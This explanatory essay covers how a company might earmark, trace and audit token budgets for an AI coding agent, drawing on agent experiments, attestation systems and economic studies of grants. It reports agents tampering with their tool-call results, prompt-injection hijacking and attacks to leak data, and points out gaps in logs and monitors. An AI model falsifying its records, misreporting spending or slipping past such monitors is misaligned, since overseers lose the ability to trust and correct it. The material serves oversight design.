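A company could state the spending limit in the agent's instructions, enforce it with software, or do both. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested these choices separately in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, using 5,835 runs, two openly available models and three levels of spending cap. The agents repaired short faulty programs. At each turn, the agent submitted a complete corrected program and learned only how many hidden tests it had passed.

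The main comparison used the larger, 30-billion-parameter model on 136 tasks. Each task ran four times under each of five conditions, for 544 runs per condition. The medium cap was 1,532 tokens, roughly what two attempts use. In one condition, the researchers enforced this cap and told the agent about it. In another, they enforced the cap but, instead of announcing it, added a neutral sentence of similar length describing the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations. This placebo separates the effect of learning the budget from the effect of reading an extra sentence.

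| Cap enforced | Sentence added to the instructions | Runs that fixed the program | Tokens per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No | Budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Yes | Placebo | 60.7% | 992 |
| Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Silently enforcing the cap reduced the success rate by 20.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens used per success to about a twelfth. Much of the token saving probably came from stopping runs that would have failed anyway. Without the cap, 136 of the 544 runs continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. If each used nearly that many, they account for almost all of the 5.5 million tokens used without the cap.

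Announcing the enforced cap changed the success rate by −2.8 points compared with the placebo (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7). Compared with saying nothing, the placebo added 7.2 points (4.0 to 10.5) and the announcement added 4.4, so a study without a placebo might have recommended the announcement. Nabi and colleagues tried only one placebo, so they can't tell whether any extra sentence would have this effect or whether mentioning an evaluation made the difference.

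Other ways of informing the agent did no better. It succeeded in 58.0% of runs with a running count of its remaining tokens and in 58.7% with a neutral line in the same place. Success with three other wordings ranged from 54.3% to 58.7%. At the tight cap, which allowed about one attempt, announcing the limit lowered success by 4.2 points compared with the placebo (0.2 to 8.1), although this was one of several secondary comparisons not adjusted for multiple testing. The size of the cap mattered much more. On a smaller set of 18 tasks, success rose from 63.0% with enough tokens for one attempt to 70.8% with enough for two and 82.4% with enough for four.

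The findings may not apply to a month of work by a stronger agent. The second model, with 4 billion parameters, fixed 11.1% of programs when it had no cap and none when it had one, so its results could not show whether announcements matter. Nabi and colleagues had planned their main test for a leading commercial model on larger software projects, but could not fund it. An agent with two attempts at a short program also has little to plan. On a larger project, it must decide which files to read and which problems to leave alone, and knowing the budget could make more difference.

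The experiment also limited total spending, whereas an earmark assigns part of a budget to a purpose. An agent may not need to know the size of its budget, but it does need to know the purpose. The company should therefore state the purpose in the instructions and have software stop charges to the grant at 2.0 million tokens. If the company later compares agents that received the earmark with agents that didn't, it should give the second group a neutral sentence of similar length. Otherwise it might credit the earmark with an effect that any added sentence would have had.

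## Trace where the resource went

The company's ledger lists all 2.0 million granted tokens under tests. Before relying on that figure, the company needs to know who made the entries, whether they cover all the spending, and whether the runs labelled as tests were used to write tests.

### Labels, bills and samples

Tracing starts with an identifier for the grant, such as "tests-May". The software that runs the agent attaches it to every model request, tool call and helper agent that works on the designated purpose. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, propose agent IDs that would make this easier. Each run of a short-lived agent would get its own ID, even if it lasted only seconds. A copy of an agent would get a new ID that records where it came from, and a helper's ID would have a verifiable link to its parent. The software can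 follow those links to attach the grant's identifier to everything the helpers spend.

The company's scheduling software should set the label when it assigns the task, because if the coding agent decides which of its runs count as tests, the label is only the agent's claim. The company also needs a rule for work that serves more than one task. The agent might read 30,000 tokens of payment code once, then use what it learned both to write a test and to add a feature. The company could split those tokens between the two tasks or assign them all to whichever came first, but it should choose before the month begins. Otherwise the agent could count all such reading against the grant.

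The next step is to compare the ledger with the model provider's bill. The provider counts tokens itself, so its total doesn't depend on the company's records. The agent's budget and the grant add up to 12.0 million tokens, and the bill should show the same total. Small differences can have innocent causes, such as requests that ran past midnight on the last day of the month. But if the bill showed 12.3 million, 0.3 million tokens would have passed through the company's account without being recorded in its ledger. This check can find missing entries but not mislabeled ones, because booking feature work as tests doesn't change the total.

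To find those, somebody has to open individual entries and check what the agent did. Suppose the ledger lists 100 test-writing tasks, but five of them were actually other work. A reviewer who inspects 20 entries at random has a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five, and would have to inspect 45 for a 95% chance. The reviewer could also pick tokens at random and inspect the tasks they belong to, which focuses the review on the tasks that used more of the grant. A task of 80,000 tokens is then twice as likely to be picked as one of 40,000.

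### Records outside the agent's reach

An agent's summary can help explain what it was trying to do, but it is weak evidence of what it did. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, the agents had altered what their tool calls returned. The table compares an agent's summary with records the agent doesn't write.

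| Record | Who writes it | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the work | The agent | The reasons it gives for its actions | Whatever it omits or gets wrong |
| Tool-call log | The software around the agent | Each tool, its inputs and its reported result | What a program does after a tool has started it |
| System log | The operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The purpose of these actions |
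| Bill | The provider | Total usage | The task behind each charge |

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a program that records what an agent does at the level of the operating system. It runs on computing clusters, where many users share the same machines. Li and colleagues built it for agents that an attacker has hijacked, for example by hiding instructions in a data file. The operator first states which files the agent may read, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may start and how much data it may move. AEGIS signs this profile and ties it to the ID that the cluster's scheduler gave the job. A monitor then records each time the agent opens a file, moves data, connects to another machine or starts a program. Every second, the monitor sends a signed summary to a separate verifier, which compares it with the profile and can have the scheduler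 slow, suspend or end the job. Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation because the signed evidence is about what a program does, while ordinary attestation is usually about which program is running.

On a single machine, AEGIS detected all four types of attack that the team had built, in three trials each, about half a second after the attack. When the team switched off any one of its four specialised checks, AEGIS missed exactly one type of attack, so the trials covered only attacks that it already had a suitable check for. In a separate controlled test, AEGIS raised no alarms over 42 harmless actions. Even if those actions were a random sample of ordinary work, they are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

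Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. For the coding agent, a profile could forbid changes outside the test folder, but it would allow worthless tests as well as good ones, since the agent saves both there.

AEGIS assumes that the people who run the cluster can be trusted. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider may not want to trust the provider. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this case, Omega, which runs agents in a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects, so that the provider can't read or alter it. Every model request, tool call and message to another agent passes through a controlling program, which checks tool calls and messages against a policy and adds an entry to a log whose format exposes later changes. Along with the result, the user gets the relevant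 part of the log and an attestation report with fingerprints (short codes that change if the data change) of the model, the agent's code, the input and the output.

Bodea and colleagues used automated proof software to verify the attestation protocol. They proved that if a user accepts a valid report, a genuine copy of Omega must have computed the result with the requested model and policy. The proof covers only the protocol and assumes that the hardware's own attestation works. The team tested its prototype without trusted boot, which verifies the software as the machine starts, or the hardware barriers that should separate agents from the controlling program.

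The team also tried to trick agents into five kinds of misbehaviour, such as emailing out private data. The attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time without policies and never succeeded with them. However, the tools were mock-ups, the team had written a policy for each kind of attack, and one kind failed only because the user had to confirm the action.

Hua and colleagues' verifiable agent insurance uses such records to settle claims. The firm that provides an agent makes promises that software can check, such as never paying anyone outside a list. It backs them with a deposit on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. The software around the agent logs each tool call with its inputs and result. After every entry, it sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log so far, which would expose any later change to those entries. If the user suspects a breach and files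 a claim, an independent verifier checks the log. The user wins by default if the log is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, so a payout doesn't prove that a promise was broken.

Hua and colleagues tested the checks on 709 runs from three benchmarks in which an agent had broken a rule. The checks caught 63.6% of these runs and raised false alarms in 6.7% of 298 runs without a breach. The team then changed the software in two of the benchmarks to record information such as the user's consent as structured data instead of as ordinary conversation. The share caught rose to 79.8%, and the false alarm rate to 7.4%.

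These averages combine very different results for different kinds of rule. In one benchmark, attackers tried to make agents send them money or private information, and the checks caught 93% of the successful attacks. In a customer-service benchmark, with rules such as checking that an order is eligible before cancelling it, they caught 18% of the runs with breaches, or 60% when they had better records. Comparing a recipient with a list is easy, but judging whether a tool call served the purpose of a grant is often more like checking the customer-service rules, because the answer depends on context that the log may not contain.

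Hua and colleagues also consider how their checks would have handled the ROME case. The checks could have flagged the unauthorised outside connection if a logged tool had opened it and recorded the address. They would have missed a connection opened inside a general-purpose command, as well as any GPU use that didn't go through a tool call. Monitoring in the operating system, as in AEGIS, covers more because it also records the programs and connections that a command starts. But AEGIS doesn't record GPU time, so for a grant of GPU-hours the company would still need the scheduler's accounts.

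### What arrived and what it should have cost

An accurate payment record may not show what reached the intended recipient. In the early 1990s, Uganda's central government paid a grant for each primary-school pupil to cover schools' costs other than wages. The ministry released the money regularly, so the central budget showed no problem. In *Local Capture*, Reinikka and Svensson (2004) surveyed the schools and found that they had received on average only 13% of the grants between 1991 and 1995. Most schools had received nothing, and local officials had captured most of the money.

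The company can likewise count the tokens used in the runs that wrote tests, rather than the tokens released by the account. Suppose the coding agent passed its grant to helpers, which passed it to further helpers, and only 13% reached test-writing runs. Then 0.26 million tokens would have gone to tests, and the company could look for the rest by following the links between parent and helper IDs.

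Even when we know how much arrived, the last recipient may be able to hide theft by inflating the receipts. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road, typically with around $8,800. Each village had to account for its whole allocation, so its reported spending matched the allocation whether or not anyone had stolen from the project. Comparing the totals, as the company does with its provider's bill, would not have revealed the theft.

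Olken therefore estimated independently what each road had cost. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in the finished road and measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel. With the road's length and width, this gave the quantities of material. Surveyors collected prices from sources outside the village and asked workers about their wages and hours. The missing share of spending was then

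missing share = ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost),

which is close to the percentage difference when the gap is small.

Even a road built without theft would have appeared to be missing material, because some sand blows off the truck and some escapes the engineers' measurements. To estimate these normal losses, Olken built four 60-metre test roads, measured the materials beforehand and had engineers estimate them again afterwards. After correcting for the losses, he found that about 24% of spending was missing on average. Olken warns that this figure could be too high if the test roads didn't capture all the normal losses. Such an error would matter less when comparing groups of villages, since similar losses affect each group.

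In one such comparison, Olken tested audits by telling a random selection of villages, before construction began, that government auditors would definitely check their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%. The share of road spending that went missing was 27.7% in villages without the announcement and 19.2% in villages with it. Olken puts the overall reduction at about 8 percentage points, although one version of the analysis gave only 4.8 points for roads alone. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, the reduction was more than large enough to make the audits cost-effective.

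Inflated quantities accounted for nearly all of the missing money. Villages reported prices accurately but claimed more materials and labour than the survey could find. This is probably because anyone can look up the price of gravel, but checking the quantity means digging up the road, which few people will do. Providers likewise publish the price of tokens, so the number used per task deserves more of a company's attention.

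Even when an audit was certain, almost 20% of spending remained unaccounted for. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of these problems were procedural. The daily expenditure ledger didn't follow the rules in half of the villages, and some receipts were missing in 17%. Villages that scored better on administration tended to have less money missing, but procedural problems don't prove theft. A messy ledger is likewise a good reason to inspect more of a coding agent's entries, but it isn't enough to conclude that the agent diverted anything.

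The deterrent effect may not carry over to AI agents. Villages that auditors visited only after construction did about as well as those they also visited during it, which suggests that the threat of an audit was enough. The effect was greatest where the village head faced re-election within two years, a pressure that AI agents don't face. Random inspections can still detect an agent's misuse of resources, but a company would have to test whether announcing them also reduces misuse.

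Officials' relatives also got more of the project's jobs in the audited villages, and the auditors didn't check who was hired. Olken suggests that one form of corruption may have replaced another, although officials might have hired relatives because they worked better. Either way, the company would be unwise to inspect the same kind of entry every month.

### The cost of 100 test-writing tasks

The company can estimate for itself how many tokens the coding agent's work should take. The agent spent 4.1 million tokens on 100 test-writing tasks, an average of 41,000 each. The company then has closely supervised copies of the agent perform 100 similar tasks. These reference runs average 37,000 tokens. By Olken's measure, ln(41,000/37,000), about 10% of the agent's spending is missing. The gap over 100 tasks is 0.4 million tokens.

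This may look like a leak, but the cost of a single task varies a great deal, because an agent sometimes succeeds at once and sometimes needs many attempts. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 of the mean, which is 32,800 tokens for the agent and 29,600 for the reference runs. The standard error of the gap between the two averages is then

√(32,800²/100 + 29,600²/100) ≈ 4,400 tokens.

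The 4,000-token gap is smaller than one standard error, so the company can't tell it from noise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4,700 to +12,700 tokens, which means the agent might use fewer tokens than the reference runs or a third more.

The company could collect more data, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. It would need about 960 tasks on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4,000 tokens. The first 100 reference runs already used 3.7 million tokens to check a grant of 2.0 million, and 960 would use more than 35 million.

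Giving the reference copies exactly the same tasks as the agent would require fewer runs, because differences in task difficulty would largely cancel out. If the two sides' token use has a correlation of 0.8, the standard error for 100 pairs falls to about 2,000 tokens. A gap of 4,000 tokens would then be right at the edge of statistical significance.

The reference runs need care for the same reason Olken needed test roads. If the copies share the agent's wasteful habits, the waste won't show up as a gap between their token use and the agent's. If the company uses a different model for the reference runs, part of the gap will come from the difference between the models. The agent and the reference runs also have to start from the same version of the code, because an agent with more code to read will use more tokens without doing anything wrong.

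### Repeating the computation

Unlike with roads, the company can check the agent's work by repeating it, which is called re-execution. The company saves the model version, settings and inputs of each run, along with the results of every tool call, and reruns a random sample. Rerunning five of the 100 tasks would use about 205,000 tokens. The company has to feed in the saved tool results, because a live website or database may have changed since the original run.

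Rerunning a model may not reproduce the recorded text exactly, even when the record is accurate. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and different chips can round the calculations differently. One changed token can alter everything after it. A checker with access to the model can avoid this problem by giving it the recorded text and calculating how likely the model was to produce each token. This takes less time than generating the text again, because the model can process all the tokens at once. If the model would almost never have written that text, the record probably misstates the model or its instructions. A company that rents a model often can't run this check itself, because it doesn't have the model's parameters.

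If the grant is for training a model, the developer can save copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the data used in between. A checker repeats the training for a few randomly chosen intervals and sees whether the result is close to the next saved copy. Researchers call such evidence a proof of training, although it isn't a mathematical proof.

The company can also use these records to estimate how much compute the training needed, because training a standard language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of data. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 83 GPU-hours on chips that sustain 400 trillion operations per second. If the ledger listed 120 GPU-hours, the company could ask how the other 37 were used.

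Zero-knowledge proofs are a stricter, cryptographic kind of evidence. Each one certifies that a particular program produced a particular output, and anyone can check it without repeating the computation or seeing the private data. Producing one for a large language model's run takes far more computing than the run itself. Hua and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement for their trusted verifier, but only for the much smaller job of checking a log against a promise, and their working version still uses the verifier.

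Hardware attestation is closer to practical use. In tests by Bodea and colleagues, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, and Omega can reuse most of this work for later requests. Attesting a request's input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Running the GPU in its protected mode reduced the model's output speed by less than 3%. But the user has to trust the chip makers, and Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks on the machine.

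These methods check only declared computations. A company could successfully repeat all 100 recorded tasks without learning of an unrecorded 101st, so it still has to compare the ledger with the bill.

If the coding agent passes every check, the company can be confident that traced use is 2.0 million tokens, enough for about 49 of the 100 tasks. It doesn't matter which 49, because moving the grant's label to other test-writing tasks wouldn't change the tests. Additional and intended use remain unknown, because the month's records don't show what the agent would have spent on tests without the grant, or what the company would have wanted it to do.

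## Test whether the earmark changed what the agent did

The company can measure additional use, which is 1.1 million tokens in the example, by comparing copies of the coding agent with and without the grant. To test whether the earmark mattered, it also needs copies that receive an unrestricted grant of the same size. An agent with more tokens will probably do more of everything, so testing might have risen even if the company had let the agent spend the 2.0 million tokens freely.

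### When an earmark should make no difference

Economic theory predicts that earmarked and unrestricted grants will often lead to the same spending. Economists usually trace the argument to Herman Southworth, who applied it to food subsidies in 1945. Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, give a modern version of the argument for SNAP, the successor to the US Food Stamp Program. Households can spend SNAP benefits only on groceries.

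Suppose an agent has its own budget Y and receives a grant G. It spends x on tests and n on other work. With an unrestricted grant, it can choose any combination that satisfies

x + n = Y + G.

With an earmarked grant, the agent can spend at most its own budget on other work (n ≤ Y). If it uses all its tokens, it must therefore spend at least the amount of the grant on tests (x ≥ G). The earmark allows every combination that meets this condition.

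Let u be the amount that the agent would spend on tests with an unrestricted grant. If u is at least G, the agent's preferred combination is still available under the earmark. It was the best of all the options, so it is also the best of those that remain, and the agent spends u on tests with either grant. If u is less than G, the agent has to spend more on tests than it would like, and it normally stops at G. Test spending under the earmark, e, is therefore

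e = max(u, G).

Suppose the coding agent spends 3.6 million tokens on tests when it receives an unrestricted grant of 2.0 million. Because this is more than the grant, the theory predicts that the agent will also spend 3.6 million on tests when the grant is earmarked for them, taking 2.0 million from the grant and 1.6 million from its own budget. The earmark would change the agent's spending only if the grant were larger than the amount the agent would spend on tests without the earmark. If the agent spends 3.0 million tokens on tests with no grant and puts 30% of any extra tokens into them, the threshold for a grant of G million tokens is G = 3.0 + 0.3G, or about 4.3 million tokens.

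The argument assumes that the agent cares how many tokens each kind of work receives, but not which account they come from. It also assumes that the agent expects no penalty for moving its own tokens and learns nothing from the earmark. The last assumption is doubtful for an AI agent, because the agent can infer from a grant for tests that the company cares about tests. An agent trained to follow instructions might write more tests for that reason alone.

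### An experiment with three groups

The company randomly assigns runs of the agent to three groups. One group gets no grant, another gets 2.0 million tokens for any task, and the last gets 2.0 million tokens for tests only. Every run also has the usual 10.0 million tokens, lasts a month, and starts from the same code and task list. Each run needs its own copy of the code, because tests that one run added to a shared copy would leave less for the others to do. In all three groups, the scheduling software determines what counts as a test.

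The messages announcing the grants should differ as little as possible. One could read "You have 2.0 million additional tokens this month, which you may use for any of your tasks, including tests." The other could change the ending to "which you may use only for tests." Runs without a grant get a neutral sentence of similar length that also mentions tests, for the same reason that Nabi and colleagues used a placebo sentence.

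*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) shows why such care is sensible. In one test, a language model plays a manager who chooses what percentage of a resource to allocate to some purpose. A second version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than an arbitrary figure, such as 87%. Any systematic difference between the answers comes from that extra question. The team built pairs like this for 30 biases, tried them on 20 models, and found evidence of every bias in at least some models. Newer models may be less easily swayed, but matching the messages takes almost no effort.

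Suppose the three groups produce these averages.

| Millions of tokens per run | Tests | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 3.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Unrestricted grant | 3.6 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Earmarked grant | 4.1 | 7.9 | 12.0 |

Of the 1.1 million additional tokens the agent spent on tests, it would have spent 0.6 million with any grant of this size. The other 0.5 million is the label effect, the extra spending on the designated purpose that an earmarked grant causes compared with an unrestricted grant of the same size. The theory predicted a label effect of zero.

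To compare grants of different sizes, let bY be the rise in test spending per token of unrestricted grant, and bG the rise per token of earmarked grant. Here bY is 0.6/2.0 = 0.30 and bG is 1.1/2.0 = 0.55. We can then define

fungibility = 1 − (bG − bY)/(1 − bY).

Fungibility is 1 minus the earmark's actual effect on test spending divided by its largest possible effect. The coding agent would have put 0.30 of each token into tests anyway, so the earmark could have added at most 0.70 per token without raising test spending by more than the grant. It added 0.25, so fungibility is 1 − 0.25/0.70, or about 0.64. A fungibility of 1 means that the earmark did nothing, and 0 means that every granted token became an additional token of testing.

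The same formula follows from the model that Feyzioglu and colleagues used for foreign aid. In their model, the recipient treats a fraction φ of an earmarked grant as ordinary income and spends the rest as the donor wishes, so that

bG = (1 − φ) + φ × bY.

Solving for φ gives the fungibility. The coding agent behaved like an agent that treated 64% of the grant as unrestricted and spent the other 36% entirely on tests.

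The coding agent withdrew 0.9 million of its own tokens from testing, or 45% of the grant. Fungibility is higher than this displaced share because it doesn't attribute to the earmark any extra testing that an unrestricted grant would also have produced.

The estimate can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It exceeds 1 if the agent spends less on tests with an earmarked grant than with an unrestricted one. It is negative if test spending rises by more than the grant. If bY is 1, the estimate is undefined, because the agent already puts every extra token into tests, leaving none for an earmark to redirect.

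### How many runs the company needs

Spending on tests will vary from run to run. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.8 million tokens. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a given size at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × variance / difference².

For a difference of 0.5 million, this is 16 × 0.64/0.25, or about 41 agent-months per group. The three groups together would use about 1.4 billion tokens, roughly 700 times the grant. The experiment makes sense only if the company gives many such grants or needs the work done in the runs anyway. The company could leave out the group without a grant if it wanted to know only the label effect, but then it couldn't calculate additional use or fungibility.

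Splitting the month into shorter runs won't necessarily save tokens. If a month consists of 20 working days whose test spending varies independently, each day has a twentieth of the month's variance and a twentieth of the difference between groups. The company would need about 820 agent-days per group, which is still 41 agent-months. Short runs give an answer sooner because the company can start hundreds at once, but they can't show how an agent plans its spending over a month.

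Matching the runs, as with the reference runs used for tracing, helps more. Each task list goes to one run in every group. If test spending has a correlation of 0.5 between runs with the same list, about 21 lists are enough.

Even the full experiment would measure fungibility only roughly. With 41 runs per group and the averages in the table, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.86. The company could be fairly sure that the earmark had some effect, but it couldn't tell whether the earmark prevented most of the displacement or only a little. If the company found no significant difference, it would need to check how large an effect the interval still allowed before concluding that the earmark was useless.

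The experiment also would not show why the earmark worked. The agent may have followed the intent of the restriction, tried to avoid a smaller grant next month, or learned from the earmark that the company wanted better tests. It could help to add a fourth group of runs, which would receive an unrestricted grant and a statement that the company hopes to see better-tested code. If these runs also spent 4.1 million tokens on tests, the stated wish would be enough to explain the label effect. If they spent 3.6 million, the restriction, or the prospect of someone checking it, would more likely be the cause.

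### Food benefits and fuel payments

Households often respond to labels even when the theory predicts they won't. SNAP is a good test because its food-only restriction rarely constrains what households spend. According to one estimate that Hastings and Shapiro cite, 84% of recipient households spend at least as much on food at home as they receive in benefits.

Hastings and Shapiro studied the purchases of nearly half a million regular customers of a large US grocery chain from 2006 to 2012. They inferred who was receiving SNAP from how customers paid. Benefits were not randomly assigned, so they estimated the effect of SNAP in three ways. They compared households' spending before and after joining the programme. They also used the timing of households' exits, which depends partly on the calendar because households must prove their eligibility again at regular intervals, often every six months.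 Finally, they looked at spending when Congress changed benefit levels in 2008 and 2009.

All three methods gave similar answers. Each dollar of benefits raised spending on eligible food by 50 to 60 cents. Hastings and Shapiro used swings in petrol prices to estimate the effect of ordinary money. When petrol became more expensive, the households had less left for everything else but hardly changed their food spending. An extra dollar of cash apparently raised food spending by 10 cents at most. The difference between benefits and cash remained when they considered only households that, before joining, had spent more on food than they would later receive in benefits.

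The data cover only one chain, so if people moved their grocery shopping there after joining SNAP, its sales to them would rise even if they spent no more on food overall. Hastings and Shapiro checked national surveys and found that receiving SNAP was only weakly related to where people shopped. *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?*, a later analysis of emergency benefits during the pandemic, used household panel data and also estimated that food spending rose by about 50 cents per dollar of benefits.

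Other studies have found smaller effects. Hastings and Shapiro cite an analysis of the original Food Stamp Program in which a dollar of stamps raised food spending by only 16 to 32 cents, with margins of error so wide that the researchers couldn't rule out that cash would have had the same effect. The closest human counterpart to the coding agent's experiment is a pair of trials that gave randomly chosen households cash instead of stamps. Wilde and Ranney concluded from these trials that households hadn't treated stamps and cash as interchangeable, while Schanzenbach thought the results were consistent with households doing so.

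Hastings and Shapiro attribute the effect to mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently according to its source. In their model, a household has a default level of food spending that rises by a dollar with each dollar of benefits, and it dislikes departing from that level. They estimate that a household would give up 0.84% of its monthly consumption to avoid the discomfort of a $100 departure.

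They also found that households on SNAP made less effort to save money on eligible food, using fewer coupons or buying fewer of the shop's own brands, but made no such change for other goods. A coding agent might likewise be careless with tokens that it can spend only on tests. The company should therefore compare faults found per token in the earmarked and unrestricted groups. If the extra 0.5 million tokens went to redundant tests, the earmark changed the agent's spending without improving the code.

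A label can affect spending even without a restriction. The UK's Winter Fuel Payment is a cash payment to older households, which may spend it on anything. In *Cash by any other name?*, Beatty, Blow and colleagues (2014) compared households on either side of the payment's age limit. They used an Engel curve, which relates a household's spending on a good to its total budget, to predict how much the households would have spent on fuel if the payment had been ordinary income. Johnstone (2011) reported from an early version that households spent 41% of the payment on fuel, compared with 3% of unlabelled income. The published version puts the share of the payment spent on fuel at 47%.

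An experiment in Morocco suggests another reason why labels work. The Tayssir programme paid families to support their children's schooling. It made the payments conditional on attendance in some areas, only labelled them as help with schooling in others, and paid nothing to a control group. Rehill and Biddle (2024), in *Heterogeneous treatment effect estimation with high-dimensional data in public policy evaluation*, recount the original finding that both kinds of payment substantially improved attendance outcomes, by almost the same amount. In their own analysis of maths scores, labelled payments did slightly better than conditional ones.

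No group received money without a label, so the study can't separate the label's effect from the money's. The families might have sent their children to school more often simply because they were less poor. Some may also have thought that the labelled payment was conditional, and Rehill and Biddle warn that its effect could shrink as families came to understand the programme. A coding agent could likewise mistakenly think it will be penalised for ignoring an earmark. The company could test this by telling the agent in some runs that nobody will penalise it for cutting its own test spending.

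### Foreign aid, and why the estimates differ

Studies of foreign aid apply the same comparison to governments. Feyzioglu and colleagues estimated how government spending in each sector changed with loans for that sector and with the government's other resources, using data from 14 countries. For energy, an extra dollar of loans raised spending by 36 cents, and an extra dollar of other resources raised it by 1 cent. For transport and communication, the figures were 92 and 10 cents.

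Devarajan and colleagues made similar estimates for 18 African countries from 1971 to 1995. A dollar of energy loans raised energy spending by 13 cents, compared with 1 cent for a dollar of domestic money. For transport and communication, the figures were 36 and 13 cents. They found no evidence that loans for agriculture, health or industry raised spending in those sectors.

Applying the formula to these figures, and to those for households, gives the following values.

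| Recipient and purpose | Extra spending per unit of ordinary money | Extra spending per earmarked or labelled unit | Fungibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, tests | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| SNAP households, food | 0 to 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.56 |
| UK older households, fuel (early version) | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 14 countries, energy | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 14 countries, transport and communication | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
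| 18 African countries, energy | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 18 African countries, transport and communication | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

Fungibility is almost the same for the coding agent and the 14 countries' energy ministries, although the agent used far more of its grant to increase spending on the designated purpose. Without an earmark, the agent would have put 30% of any new tokens into tests, while the governments would have put almost none of their new money into energy. A principal who looks only at the increase in spending could mistake an agent that already favors the designated purpose for one that respects the earmark.

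Some of the variation is probably error. Donors don't hand out loans at random, and a government that plans to build roads may both borrow for roads and spend more of its own money on them. Feyzioglu and colleagues had no data on grants by sector. If sectors that got more loans also got more grants, the loans would appear more effective than they were. Some aid also never enters the recipient's budget. Where the data vary little, the estimates can be too imprecise to use. The same study gives fungibility values of 1.33 for health and −0.60 for education, with standard errors larger than 1.

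Other differences may be real. Devarajan and colleagues summarise single-country studies by Pack and Pack, which found that aid was completely fungible in the Dominican Republic, partly fungible in Sri Lanka and not fungible in Indonesia. In the model by Devarajan and colleagues, such differences would come from the penalty for moving money. They couldn't observe how closely donors watched each government, so they used the number of donors as a proxy, reasoning that each donor finds it harder to monitor its aid when there are many others. Loans for transport and for education were more fungible in countries with more donors, but the other four sectors showed no clear relation.

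A company could create the same problem if several departments gave the coding agent tokens for tests. Each might count the agent's usual 3.0 million tokens of testing as evidence that it was keeping up its own effort, while nobody checked whether total test spending rose by the sum of the grants. One ledger for all the departments would prevent this.

An earmark's effect also depends on what the recipient was already buying. When Devarajan and colleagues excluded Botswana, whose figures were unusual, they found that African governments spent nearly all education aid on education. Teachers' wages made up almost 95% of education budgets, and the researchers suggest that aid paid for nearly everything else. If so, governments had little spending of their own on books and buildings that they could cut when aid arrived. The company could create a similar situation by earmarking tokens for a kind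 of test that the agent hardly ever writes. The agent could still spend fewer tokens on its ordinary tests, so the company would have to measure all of the agent's testing.

### Offsets that come later

The answer can also depend on how long researchers watch. *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (Gordon, 2003) studies Title I, the US programme that gives school districts extra money for disadvantaged children. Poor districts get larger grants but have less money of their own, so simply comparing districts would confuse the effect of the grants with the effect of poverty.

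Gordon solved this with the census. The grant formula used counts of poor children that the government updated only once a decade. When the new counts took effect between the 1992 and 1993 school years, some districts' grants changed sharply even though poverty had changed only gradually. States and localities had no reason to change their school funding sharply at the same moment, except in response to the grants.

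At first, school spending rose dollar for dollar with the grants. But within three years, local governments had cut their own contributions so much that spending was little or no higher than it would have been without the increase in grants. Someone who looked only at the first year would have concluded that all the grant money went to extra school spending. That conclusion would have fit the flypaper effect, the common finding that grants to a government raise its spending by more than giving the same amount to its citizens would.

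The law did require districts to keep up their own funding, but state and local funding could fall by up to 10% a year without a penalty. Title I made up about 2% of the average district's spending, so a district could cut its own funding by the full amount of a grant increase without coming near the limit. A similar rule for the coding agent would be weak even if it applied only to tests. If the agent cut its own test spending by 10% each month, it would go from 3.0 million tokens to less than 2.0 million in four months while still complying with the rule.

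In *Local Responses to Federal Grants*, Cascio, Gordon and Reber (2013) studied the start of the same programme in the American South. Each grant dollar raised school spending by 50 cents in the average district, and by more in districts that were less able to offset the grant by cutting local taxes. This supports the idea that a recipient's opportunities to divert money matter as well as its preferences. The coding agent has such opportunities, because it can move its tokens to other work within seconds.

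A month-long experiment might therefore miss a slower response. An agent that keeps notes from one month to the next could learn that nobody objects when it withdraws its own tokens, and withdraw more. With such an agent, the company should run the experiment for several months and let each copy keep its memory. An agent that starts each month without its notes can't learn this unless someone retrains it or changes its instructions.

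People may also offset a grant. In Gordon's study, local governments reduced the funding that school districts received. A manager who sees that the coding agent has a grant for tests might likewise cut the agent's ordinary budget from 10.0 to 9.0 million tokens. The experiment wouldn't reveal this, because it keeps every run's ordinary budget fixed. The company would have to check whether its managers cut the ordinary budgets of agents that receive real grants.

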